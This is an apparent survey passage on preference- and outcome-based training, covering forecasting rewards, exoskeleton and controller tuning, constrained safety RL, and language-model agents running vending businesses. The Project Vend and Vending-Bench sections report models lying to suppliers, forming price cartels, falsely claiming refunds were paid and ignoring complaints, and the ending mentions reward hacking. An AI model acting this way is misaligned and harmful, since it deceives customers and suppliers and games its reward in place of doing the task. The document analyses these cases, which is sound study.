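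The alternative is for one model to forecast the whole range of possible demand and a separate rule to pick the quantile. A pharmacy that must never run out and a bakery that throws away its leftovers can then use the same forecast, and a manager can change the cost ratio without retraining the model. Decision-focused learning makes more sense when the model can't be accurate everywhere and has to be most accurate where mistakes cost the most.

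Keeping the steps apart works only if the forecasts describe the whole range of outcomes well, and fine-tuning for accuracy can make them worse at this. Xie and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a new training loss improved single-number forecasts but could make quantile forecasts worse. An engineer who checked only the average error would have counted the change as progress, even though it could have raised costs for a shop that relies on the 0.9 quantile.

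### Forecasting events

Language models can forecast one-off events, such as whether a politician will win an election, and researchers have also used outcomes in place of human labels for this task. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

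The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. If that probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. Pairs ranked by the outcome lack this property. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two forecasts put it at 70% and 90%. When the event happens, 90% is closer, so it wins seven comparisons out of ten. But its expected Brier score is 0.25, against 0.21 for the honest forecast. The labels reward overconfidence.

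Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, used pairs of this kind. They took questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and had two language models with 14 billion parameters write two different lines of reasoning for each question. Whichever ended in a probability closer to the outcome became the chosen one, and DPO trained on 9,427 pairs. On 2,300 later questions, the results were:

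| Brier score | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| DPO with random labels | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| DPO with labels from outcomes | 0.200 | 0.197 |

Training on random labels shows how much a model improves just from seeing more text about the news. That exposure accounts for a third of Phi-4's improvement and none of DeepSeek's, so the models learned something from the outcomes. The same control for TimeHF would show how much its labels contributed.

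The trained models also made more extreme forecasts. DeepSeek's share of excellent forecasts, with a Brier score below 0.05, rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while its share of very bad ones, above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Turtel and colleagues point out that the excellent forecasts outweighed the bad ones. That is true of the average score, but someone who acts on every forecast might care more about the extra failures. They also argue that the squared error in the Brier score discourages overconfidence. It does when the score is the training loss, but here the score could affect only how forecasts were ranked, and squared error ranks them in the same order as absolute error.

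A second paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), uses the negative Brier score itself as the reward. This should remove the incentive to exaggerate, but standard GRPO brought it back. Suppose a group again contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%, for an event with a 70% chance. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the closer forecast always receives an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the difference between their scores. The 90% forecast then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which rewards exaggeration. Without the division, it gains 0.04 when the event happens and loses 0.16 when it doesn't, which averages −0.02.

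The experiments used groups of four. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were, but the model sometimes produced gibberish until the researchers added penalties for it.

The best version, which combined seven forecasts from a model trained with a related method, scored 0.190 on 1,265 questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Even so, simulated one-share bets against those prices cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52. Almost all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. A forecaster can therefore be less accurate than the market overall and still be useful for deciding when to bet against it, though every model in the test, including the untrained one, made some profit.

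Later projects have kept the Brier reward and let the model find its own evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes agents that search for information on live questions and learn once the answers are known. An agent that fails to give a valid probability receives −1, the same as for being certain and wrong. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, meaning its stated probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely, and it made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. That difference in scores is tiny, and by the usual definition neither model did better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, perhaps because bettors were also undecided on many of the questions.

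Outcomes are slow to arrive, so some researchers use market prices as the reward instead. Xu and colleagues note that a price gives the model something to learn from every day, but also contains the traders' mistakes and their tendency to follow one another. Because the labels come from traders, a model that learns them perfectly will forecast what traders believe.

### Should people have any part in the labels?

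Cazaux and colleagues argue for replacing human preferences with a reward based on squared error. They describe the history of RLHF as a gradual removal of subjectivity, in which labellers first graded answers and later only picked the better of two. They say their reward completes this process at far lower cost. *TimeRFT* (2026) makes a similar case, noting that a time series provides a true value for every step of the forecast, so there is no need to train a reward model.

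If accuracy is the goal, human judgments are unnecessary, because a person asked which of two forecasts came closer to actual sales can only match the calculation or get it wrong. But GRPO improved accuracy only modestly on the financial data that Cazaux and colleagues used. With half of the encoder's layers frozen, it reduced mean squared error from 0.202 to 0.195 for financial companies and from 0.120 to 0.118 for industrial ones, and left it at 0.124 for technology companies.

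A computed reward still contains somebody's judgement about which errors matter. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with a reward that is a weighted sum of several measures. One measure gives up to 0.2 points for finding the peaks in a series and up to 0.2 for finding the troughs. A retailer preparing for a holiday rush might well want extra credit for peaks, but would probably care less about troughs. *LangTime* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also combines several measures with adjustable weights, then subtracts a squared-error penalty for departing from the reference model. None of these weights comes from the cost of a wrong decision, though the same training methods would work if they did.

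A judge might also consider qualities that error measures don't capture. In *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write investment advice from share-price charts. The judge, a second language model that could see the following week's prices, ranked candidate pieces of advice on their predictions, reasoning and handling of risk. They then used DPO to train the small model on the best and worst candidates. They argue that hindsight lets the judge tell sound analysis from a lucky guess.

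It could just as easily have the opposite effect, since a judge who knows that the price fell may find the pessimistic reasoning more convincing. In tests, the trained model predicted the direction of the price correctly in 57.9% of cases, up from 50.7% before training. But the price rose in 68.1% of the cases counted, so always predicting a rise would have done better. The model's predictions of a fall were right 31.7% of the time, which is about what chance would give, since the price fell in 31.9% of cases. Another language model preferred the trained model's advice to that of a much larger model in 56.8% of comparisons, but no human expert checked whether the advice was good.

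### Forecasts that people like

Asking people which forecasts they like can also reward inaccurate ones. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The channel exaggerated deliberately, because people resent a forecaster who fails to warn them of rain but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus.

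A broadcaster who forecasts a 20% chance of rain when the chance is 5% looks like a shop that orders 126 cases when it expects to sell 100, since both lean towards the less harmful error. But the shop's order makes no claim about expected sales, while the broadcaster's forecast misstates how often it will rain. Suppose someone rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 1 and getting wet at 9. Carrying it is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 1 in 9, or about 11%. At 5%, leaving it at home has an average loss of 0.45, compared with 1 for carrying it, but the exaggerated forecast leads this person to carry it. Someone who minds getting wet even more could use an accurate forecast and carry an umbrella at a lower chance of rain.

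DPO on viewers' ratings would probably teach a model the same exaggeration, because the ratings reflect whom people blame. Labels based on error, like TimeHF's, prevent this, but they don't keep a shop from running out of stock. A low forecast can even seem correct, because the shop orders too little and so has little to sell. If a retailer instead trained the model on its planners' preferences, and planners were blamed only for empty shelves, the model would learn to forecast high, and the retailer would no longer know how much its customers were likely to buy.

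## When is comparison a good way to set a controller, and when must limits be written down?

No instrument measures how comfortable a pair of powered legs feels to the person wearing them, so comparisons can help engineers set the controller, the program that repeatedly reads sensors and adjusts the machine in response, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating. *More isn’t always better* studies motorised boots that help the ankle push off the ground. Their controller sets the torque, or twisting force, 200 times a second, which is too fast for anyone to label each decision. People instead try two settings, such as a stronger and a weaker push, and say which they prefer. The controller then uses the chosen setting for thousands of decisions.

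### Finding a setting with a few comparisons

Preferential Bayesian optimisation assumes that every setting has a hidden utility for the person. It starts with a probability distribution over these utilities and selects two settings to compare. The person picks the better one, and the method updates the distribution and selects another pair.

Suppose an exoskeleton can take steps of 10, 13 or 16 centimetres, and each is equally likely to be the wearer's favourite. Utility falls by 1 for every 3 centimetres away from the favourite, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The wearer tries 10 and 13 and prefers 13. Someone whose favourite was 10 would give this answer with probability σ(−1), or 27%, and anyone else with probability σ(1), or 73%. The wearer then tries 16 and still prefers 13:

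| Probability of being the favourite | 10 cm | 13 cm | 16 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After preferring 13 to 10 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| After also preferring 13 to 16 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

One way to choose the next setting is Thompson sampling, which draws one possible utility function at random from the current distribution and tests the setting that maximizes it. After the first answer, it would return to setting 10 only 16% of the time. Most trials therefore go to promising settings, but an early mistake by the wearer doesn't rule out any setting.

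Real systems usually replace the three possible favourites with a Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar settings have similar utilities. An answer about 13 centimetres then also gives information about 12 and 14, so a few comparisons can cover many settings.

### When the judge wears the machine

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used comparisons to set the step length of Atalante, an exoskeleton built to restore walking to people with impaired legs. Three volunteers without disabilities each completed 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They compared each trial with the one before and could also ask for longer or shorter steps. They then ranked the gaits the model rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the model's, which would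 happen by chance once in 216 times. The researchers also measured how much energy the volunteers burned, but could not infer their preferences from it because the exoskeleton does the walking.

A second study, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), tuned six settings at once, including step width and pelvis tilt. With ten values each, these allow a million combinations, so the algorithm searched only a random line through the best combination found so far, plus those already tried. Six volunteers without disabilities each made 30 trials in about an hour, then compared their predicted best gait with four random ones, a weak baseline. The predicted gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons, but one volunteer preferred the random gait three times out of four.

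The volunteers wanted different things, and neither of two formulas suited everyone. One formula favoured dynamic stability, in which balance depends on where the next foot lands. It predicted all of one volunteer's choices and only 12.5% of another's. The other formula favoured static stability, in which the body's weight stays over the foot. It predicted all of the second volunteer's choices and half of the first's.

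With only two settings, people may not need a comparison algorithm. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), 24 people without disabilities tuned the torque and timing of ankle exoskeletons themselves. They used a blank grid on a touchscreen, without knowing what either axis did, and settled on a preference in 105 seconds on average. Preferred torques ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, while one person's repeated choices typically varied by only 1.7, so most of the differences between people were real. Height and weight, which experts often use to tune such devices, had no effect on the preferred settings, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

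A grid can't show four settings, so the follow-up study, *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), had users compare options in pairs again. According to the university's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, an algorithm generated variations on what earlier users had liked, a neural network ranked them, and each new option appeared next to the user's previous choice.

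Comparison works even better for hearing aids. Widex's SoundSense Learn lets wearers choose between two sound settings, which they can hear within seconds of each other in the same noisy restaurant. Wearers can therefore try both settings from nearly the same starting point, which most physical actions don't allow. Exoskeleton users have to compare one walk with their memory of another, and Tucker and colleagues found that users had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once.

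A wearer's preference is good evidence of comfort but weaker evidence of benefit. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* points out that nobody knows whether users prefer settings that are good for them in the long term. In Ingraham and colleagues' study, newcomers wanted more torque as they gained experience, yet *More isn't always better* found that higher torque did not consistently improve balance. Tuning for comfort can also fail to find the controller a wearer prefers. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one participant preferred the initial controller to the one produced by comfort-based tuning.

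Engineers computed a library of gaits for the Atalante exoskeleton in advance, under constraints that made the walking stable. The volunteers who wore it only chose among those gaits by comparing them, so they never had to judge whether a gait would make them fall.

### An engineer's comparisons

The judge can also be an engineer who knows what good control looks like but can't express it as a formula. Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, tested this with model predictive control (MPC). The controller uses a model of the machine to predict the next several steps, and picks the actions with the lowest weighted sum of errors and abrupt changes. It carries out the first action, then recalculates. Someone has to choose the weights, how far ahead to look and how often to recalculate.

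The paper's first author made these choices in two simulations, with 50 runs and 49 comparisons in each. In the first, the controller had to lower the concentration of a chemical in a reactor quickly without changing the coolant temperature too abruptly. The result was about as good as automatic tuning with a formula, and comparison saved the work of writing that formula, which had taken the researchers several attempts. In the second, a car had to overtake another, and the researchers never found a formula that worked. They reported that comparisons led to satisfactory driving, but one of them had made the comparisons.

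The controller enforced two limits on coolant temperature directly, so no preference from the comparisons could override them. The temperature had to stay between 284 and 310 kelvin and change by at most 10 kelvin per step. Direct enforcement is easy for a quantity the controller sets itself. For quantities it only influences, the general method allows violations but penalizes them, because otherwise there might be no permissible action.

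The overtaking test left one limit to the engineer's judgement. Each calculation had to finish before the next was due, and she gave this top priority when comparing runs. The winning controller took up to 0.081 of the available 0.085 seconds. It might miss the limit on a slower computer, and a program could have rejected every setting that lacked a comfortable margin.

The search may also try settings that make the machine unstable. Zhu and colleagues suggest stopping such runs early and, if both runs in a pair fail, preferring the one that lasted longer. This preference helps the search, but on a real reactor an unstable run could cause damage. They also propose training a classifier to mark bad regions for the search to avoid, but training it would first require some bad results.

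More recent work, including *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) and *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), aims to learn the controller's objective itself from comparisons.

### Systems with a cost and limits

For much of the infrastructure that controllers run, engineers can write the objective down, usually as a cost to reduce and limits to respect:

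| System | Typical cost | Typical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Building heating | Energy bill | Room temperatures within a set range |
| Data-centre cooling | Electricity used for cooling | Maximum temperature of the air reaching the servers |
| Traffic signals | Waiting time | No green light for conflicting directions, enough time to cross on foot |
| Power dispatch | Cost of generation | Supply equal to demand, no overloaded lines |

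Meters and sensors record most of these quantities, so asking people to compare outcomes would add noise to something engineers can already measure. The people affected often couldn't judge the outcomes either. A resident whose lights are on can't tell that a power line is close to overheating. Comparisons could still settle what only people know, such as which of two temperature schedules an office finds more comfortable, provided both stay within the limits.

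### Training with a bound on cost

Engineers can combine the two approaches by training a policy on a preference reward r while limiting a cost c, such as the share of days on which a pressure limit is exceeded. Constrained training aims to

maximise expected r, subject to expected c ≤ d.

The usual method turns the bound into a penalty, so that the policy maximises

expected r − λ · (expected c − d).

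The multiplier λ changes after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the cost measured in that round and η is a step size. If the policy exceeds the bound, the penalty grows, and if it stays below, the penalty shrinks.

Suppose the occupants of a building like it to warm up fast. Fast heating has a reward of 3 but exceeds the boiler's pressure limit on 10% of mornings. Slow heating has a reward of 2 and never exceeds it. The bound d on how often the limit may be exceeded is 2%, the step size η is 50, and the penalty weight λ starts at 0, so the policy first chooses fast heating. Each round of fast heating raises λ by 50 × 0.08 = 4. After three rounds λ is 12, and the penalty on fast heating is 12 × 0.10 = 1.2, more than its reward advantage of 1. The policy then switches to slow heating, which lowers λ by 50 × 0.02 = 1 each round until fast heating scores higher again.

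Training settles into one fast-heating round for every four slow ones. The violation rate averages exactly 2% over rounds, but an engineer who installs the policy from a fast round gets five times the permitted rate. Smaller steps and policies that mix the two kinds of heating can reduce this swing. Even then, a 2% average limit permits a violation on one morning in fifty. This may be fine for a chilly office but not for a boiler that could burst, which needs a relief valve that opens whatever the policy does.

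Comparisons also can't show whether a policy meets the bound, because they leave a constant in the learned cost undetermined, as they do with rewards. Labellers therefore have to say whether an outcome is acceptable as well as which of two is safer. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) learns a reward and a constraint together, which requires separate labels for task performance and safety, as Lin and Brown point out.

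### Inferring a safety rule from a crowd

Lin and Brown tried to do without separate labels by looking for a safety preference that users with different goals share. They prove that a reward model trained on unlimited pooled labels ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one if each user's penalty for an unsafe step is greater than

2 × (number of steps) × (largest task reward or loss per step).

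With 100 steps and task rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty has to exceed 200, because a safe course of action could lose a point at every step while an unsafe one gains a point, a gap of 200. If the number of steps doubles, so does the required penalty.

Even then, the model's ranking doesn't limit what a policy will do on a new task. Suppose the learned reward is 1 point higher for a safe route than for an unsafe one, but the new task's reward is 5 points higher for the unsafe route. If an engineer adds the two rewards, the unsafe route scores 4 points higher. The safe route scores higher only if the engineer gives the learned reward more than five times the weight of the task reward, and the engineer may not know this in advance.

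Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their method infers groups of users from the labels and trains a skill for each, such as running or standing still. A second policy switches between these skills to earn the new task's reward. The skills should avoid forbidden areas if every group does.

The table shows averages over six simulated environments. Task reward is relative to an algorithm that knew the true safety rule, and violations are relative to a policy that ignored safety:

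| Training | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and pooled preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Switching between skills (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task reward and comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Algorithm that knew the safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Skills worked better than adding the rewards, but in one environment 7% to 17% of the violations remained. Labels about safety alone did about as well as knowing the rule, so organisations should probably ask a separate safety question if they can. These results are a best case, because a program generated every label and all the simulated users followed the same safety rule. Randomly flipping some labels increased violations.

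### Asking people why

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, asked real people directly about safety in a car-racing game where driving on the grass or kerb counts as unsafe. They first trained a model to simulate the game from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, to produce examples of unsafe driving without doing anything dangerous in the real environment.

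For each pair of clips, a labeller marked each clip as safe or unsafe, and chose the better one only if both were safe. A safe clip paired with an unsafe one received a label of 1, while the better of two safe clips received 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. No finite gap corresponds to a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

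With 500 comparisons, preferences alone had no clear effect on how often the car left the road. Adding the safety answers significantly reduced this and took only a few minutes longer, about 66 minutes of labelling in total. The car slowed down for bends, which lowered its score compared with one of the two versions without safety answers. Kazantzidis and colleagues also prove that safety labels have a stronger influence on an uncertain model during training. They present this as proof that their reward model prioritises safety, but it does not limit how often the car will leave the road.

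With a second labeller's answers, the car also stayed on the road in the tests. Among pairs that both people answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those showing unsafe driving and 23% of the rest, so they agreed more about safety than about good driving. The method still worked well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about safe clips, but it tolerated errors in only about 10% of the answers about unsafe clips and broke down above 15%.

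A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, with a separate label weight for each hazard. Lowering the weight for potholes from 1 to 0.95 kept the car on the road almost all the time but made it hit more potholes, and lowering the weight for grass did the reverse. The hazards also affected one another. Giving collisions less weight made the car hit more potholes as well, because other cars knocked it into them.

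## What happens when a language model trained on preferences runs a business task?

The language models that companies use for business tasks can be trained on very different kinds of preference labels. Some models learn directly from a commercial result, such as which advertisement drew more clicks. Others learn from people's comparisons of conversational replies, and companies later use them to manage prices, stock or refunds, which those comparisons may never have covered.

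### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest new versions of an advertiser's ad text. The advertiser can run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often. A person therefore still approves the wording, but nobody reviews which version each user sees.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a new model for this tool. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad while keeping the picture, title and target audience fixed. The researchers used these records to build about 7 million pairs of texts, ranking the two texts in each pair by click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click.

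On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noisy labels probably account for some of the errors. Each text needed at least 2,000 views to qualify. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, 2,000 views of each bring about 62 and 66 clicks on average. The better text then gets more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even someone who knew the true rates would disagree with about a third of those labels.

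The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, adding a length penalty because the model tended to write too much. The reward kept rising, but after a while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose a version from before this happened, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human comparisons.

In a ten-week A/B test from February to April 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

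Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign of satisfaction. More versions give the delivery system more ads to choose from, so better wording may explain only part of the extra clicks.

The researchers describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks, not sales, because purchases are too rare to give reliable labels. Suppose 1,000 views used to bring 31 clicks and now bring 33. If the two extra visitors clicked because of a striking phrase and bought nothing, the advertiser has gained nothing, and has lost money if it pays per click.

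The labels reflect even less of what readers want. Like clicks on Kuaishou's notifications, they don't show whether a reader was disappointed after clicking or irritated by something they didn't click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future versions should also account for creativity, the advertiser's preferred tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but only variety directly concerns readers.

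### A helpful assistant runs a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, an AI safety company whose staff restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesalers. The prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

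The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let many other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. The cubes were popular in the office, and Claudius sold them at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

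Anthropic speculates that training the model as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. For example, suppose a customer asks for 25% off a $10 cube that cost the shop $8. Saying yes would lose the shop 50 cents, but a labeller who compares a friendly yes with a polite no, without seeing the shop's accounts, may well prefer the yes. If labellers do so 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the yes a reward advantage of about 1. At β = 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective then multiplies the odds of a yes by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a mild preference among labellers can produce a model that almost always agrees.

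Nobody has tested whether preference training made Claudius too eager to please. Testing this would require running the same shop with versions of one model that differ only in their preference training. Some of its failures also don't fit that explanation. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A model that was too eager to please would have accepted and made $85. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic blames many of the mistakes on missing tools and prompts that weren't careful enough, and describes learning and memory as substantial problems.

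### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up on the shop's second phase, reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared. The business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, but did not train either to run a shop. It also gave Claudius, the shop's AI agent, a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for checking prices, and a constant view of each item's cost. A person still had to confirm purchases from suppliers.

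Anthropic considers mandatory procedures one of the most useful changes. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions, was less successful. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which gave up the full price of an item. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

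It is unclear which change improved the results most, because the models, tools and prompts all changed during the experiment, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The agents were still too agreeable. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic again writes only that it suspects helpfulness training caused many of the problems.

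These customers were also unusual in that many tried to make Claudius misbehave for fun. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven such machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry.

### Models told to maximise their bank balance

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), models often lost track of the task. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and then sent emails protesting fees charged after the closure.

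Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 to run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers may ask for refunds. Each model reads in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

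Newer models make much more money, but many of them treat suppliers, customers or rivals badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. The balances below come from games played alone, while the conduct also covers games in the arena:

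| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

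In one game, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. Claude World reports that the same model's end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

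Ignoring complaints saved Opus 5 very little. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per game, roughly 1% of its average balance when playing alone. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring complaint emails would save money and had no clear penalty.

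GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds but was dishonest with its rivals. A Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other models to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. After they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5, but the management never intervened in any dispute.

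The instruction to maximise profit can't fully explain this conduct, because GPT-6 Astra earned the most under the same instruction without lying. The prompt in Project Vend also asked for profit, yet Claudius gave its stock away. Project Vend differed from the simulation in the model, the tools and the wording of the goal, though, and Claudius dealt with real colleagues who kept asking for favours. A more informative experiment would keep the model and the simulation fixed and change only the prompt, for example by adding that the company honours valid refunds and tells suppliers the truth.

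It is also unclear whether the models would behave this way in a real business. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's own tests found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. Andon Labs' founder replies that nobody has shown that models reliably tell a simulation from reality.

### Approval, profit and fair dealing

A shop can please its customers, make money for its owner and deal fairly with everyone, but these are different targets. Suppose a customer's $3 drink leaked, and the shop's policy promises a refund. The model could respond in four ways:

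| Response | Customer's rating of the reply | Cost to the owner | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the $3 | High | $3 | Yes |
| Refund the $3 and add a $20 gift | Highest | $23 | To the customer, but not to the owner |
| Promise a refund and never pay it | High | $0 | No |
| Ignore the email | Low | $0 | No |

Labels based on the customer's rating would favour the gift, and they could not distinguish a real refund from an empty promise. If the labels were based on the shop's balance that evening, they would favour paying nothing and treat a lie the same as silence. Over a longer period, the balance might fall because angry customers stop coming, but a false quote that the supplier never discovers would not reduce it.

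A careful manager could mark the plain refund as best, but the label would not record why. A model could fit that label by learning to refund every complaint, including invented ones. To learn the manager's standard, it would need many comparisons in which the options rank differently on approval, cost and fairness, or separate labels for each.

Anthropic suggests that reinforcement learning could eventually reward sound business decisions and discourage selling at a loss. Such training would probably have helped Claudius. But if profit were the only measure of a sound decision, the reward would favor the owner instead of the customer and still leave out suppliers and rivals. A ban on inventing quotes, like a rule to stop at stop signs, works better as a fixed limit than as one more term in the reward.

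Someone also has to define fair dealing. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived its rivals when it broke the price agreement, but it also made drinks a cent cheaper for customers, whom the agreement was designed to overcharge. If fair dealing were measured by counting broken promises, staying in the cartel would look like good behaviour. A norm for the shopkeeper's role could forbid both the agreement and the deception.

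### Do newer models do better?

Newer models earn more on Vending-Bench 2. Opus 4.6 raised the record from $5,478 to $8,018 in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly doubled that by September. Their conduct has improved less steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and deceived no one, but also earned less. Soon afterwards, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that another Claude model had lied to a supplier and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The later Opus 5.5 did not collude, but GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

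High scores in this simulation don't show that language models are the best tool for managing stock. *AutoVend* (2026) tests them on a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five models did worse than a rule-based inventory system.

Real businesses have proved harder still. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five online businesses with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. All fifteen lost money:

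| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge whether a new business will succeed, since advertising costs come first and sales may follow later. Ranking the models by profit over that period also favours the one that spends least. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it.

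## How does a wrong reward behave once its outputs change the world?

Kuaishou's feed learned to find videos that its reward model overrated, and a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it. Both systems raised their scores without doing the intended task. A few general mechanisms cause such failures, and most of them also affect chatbots.

### Too much optimisation

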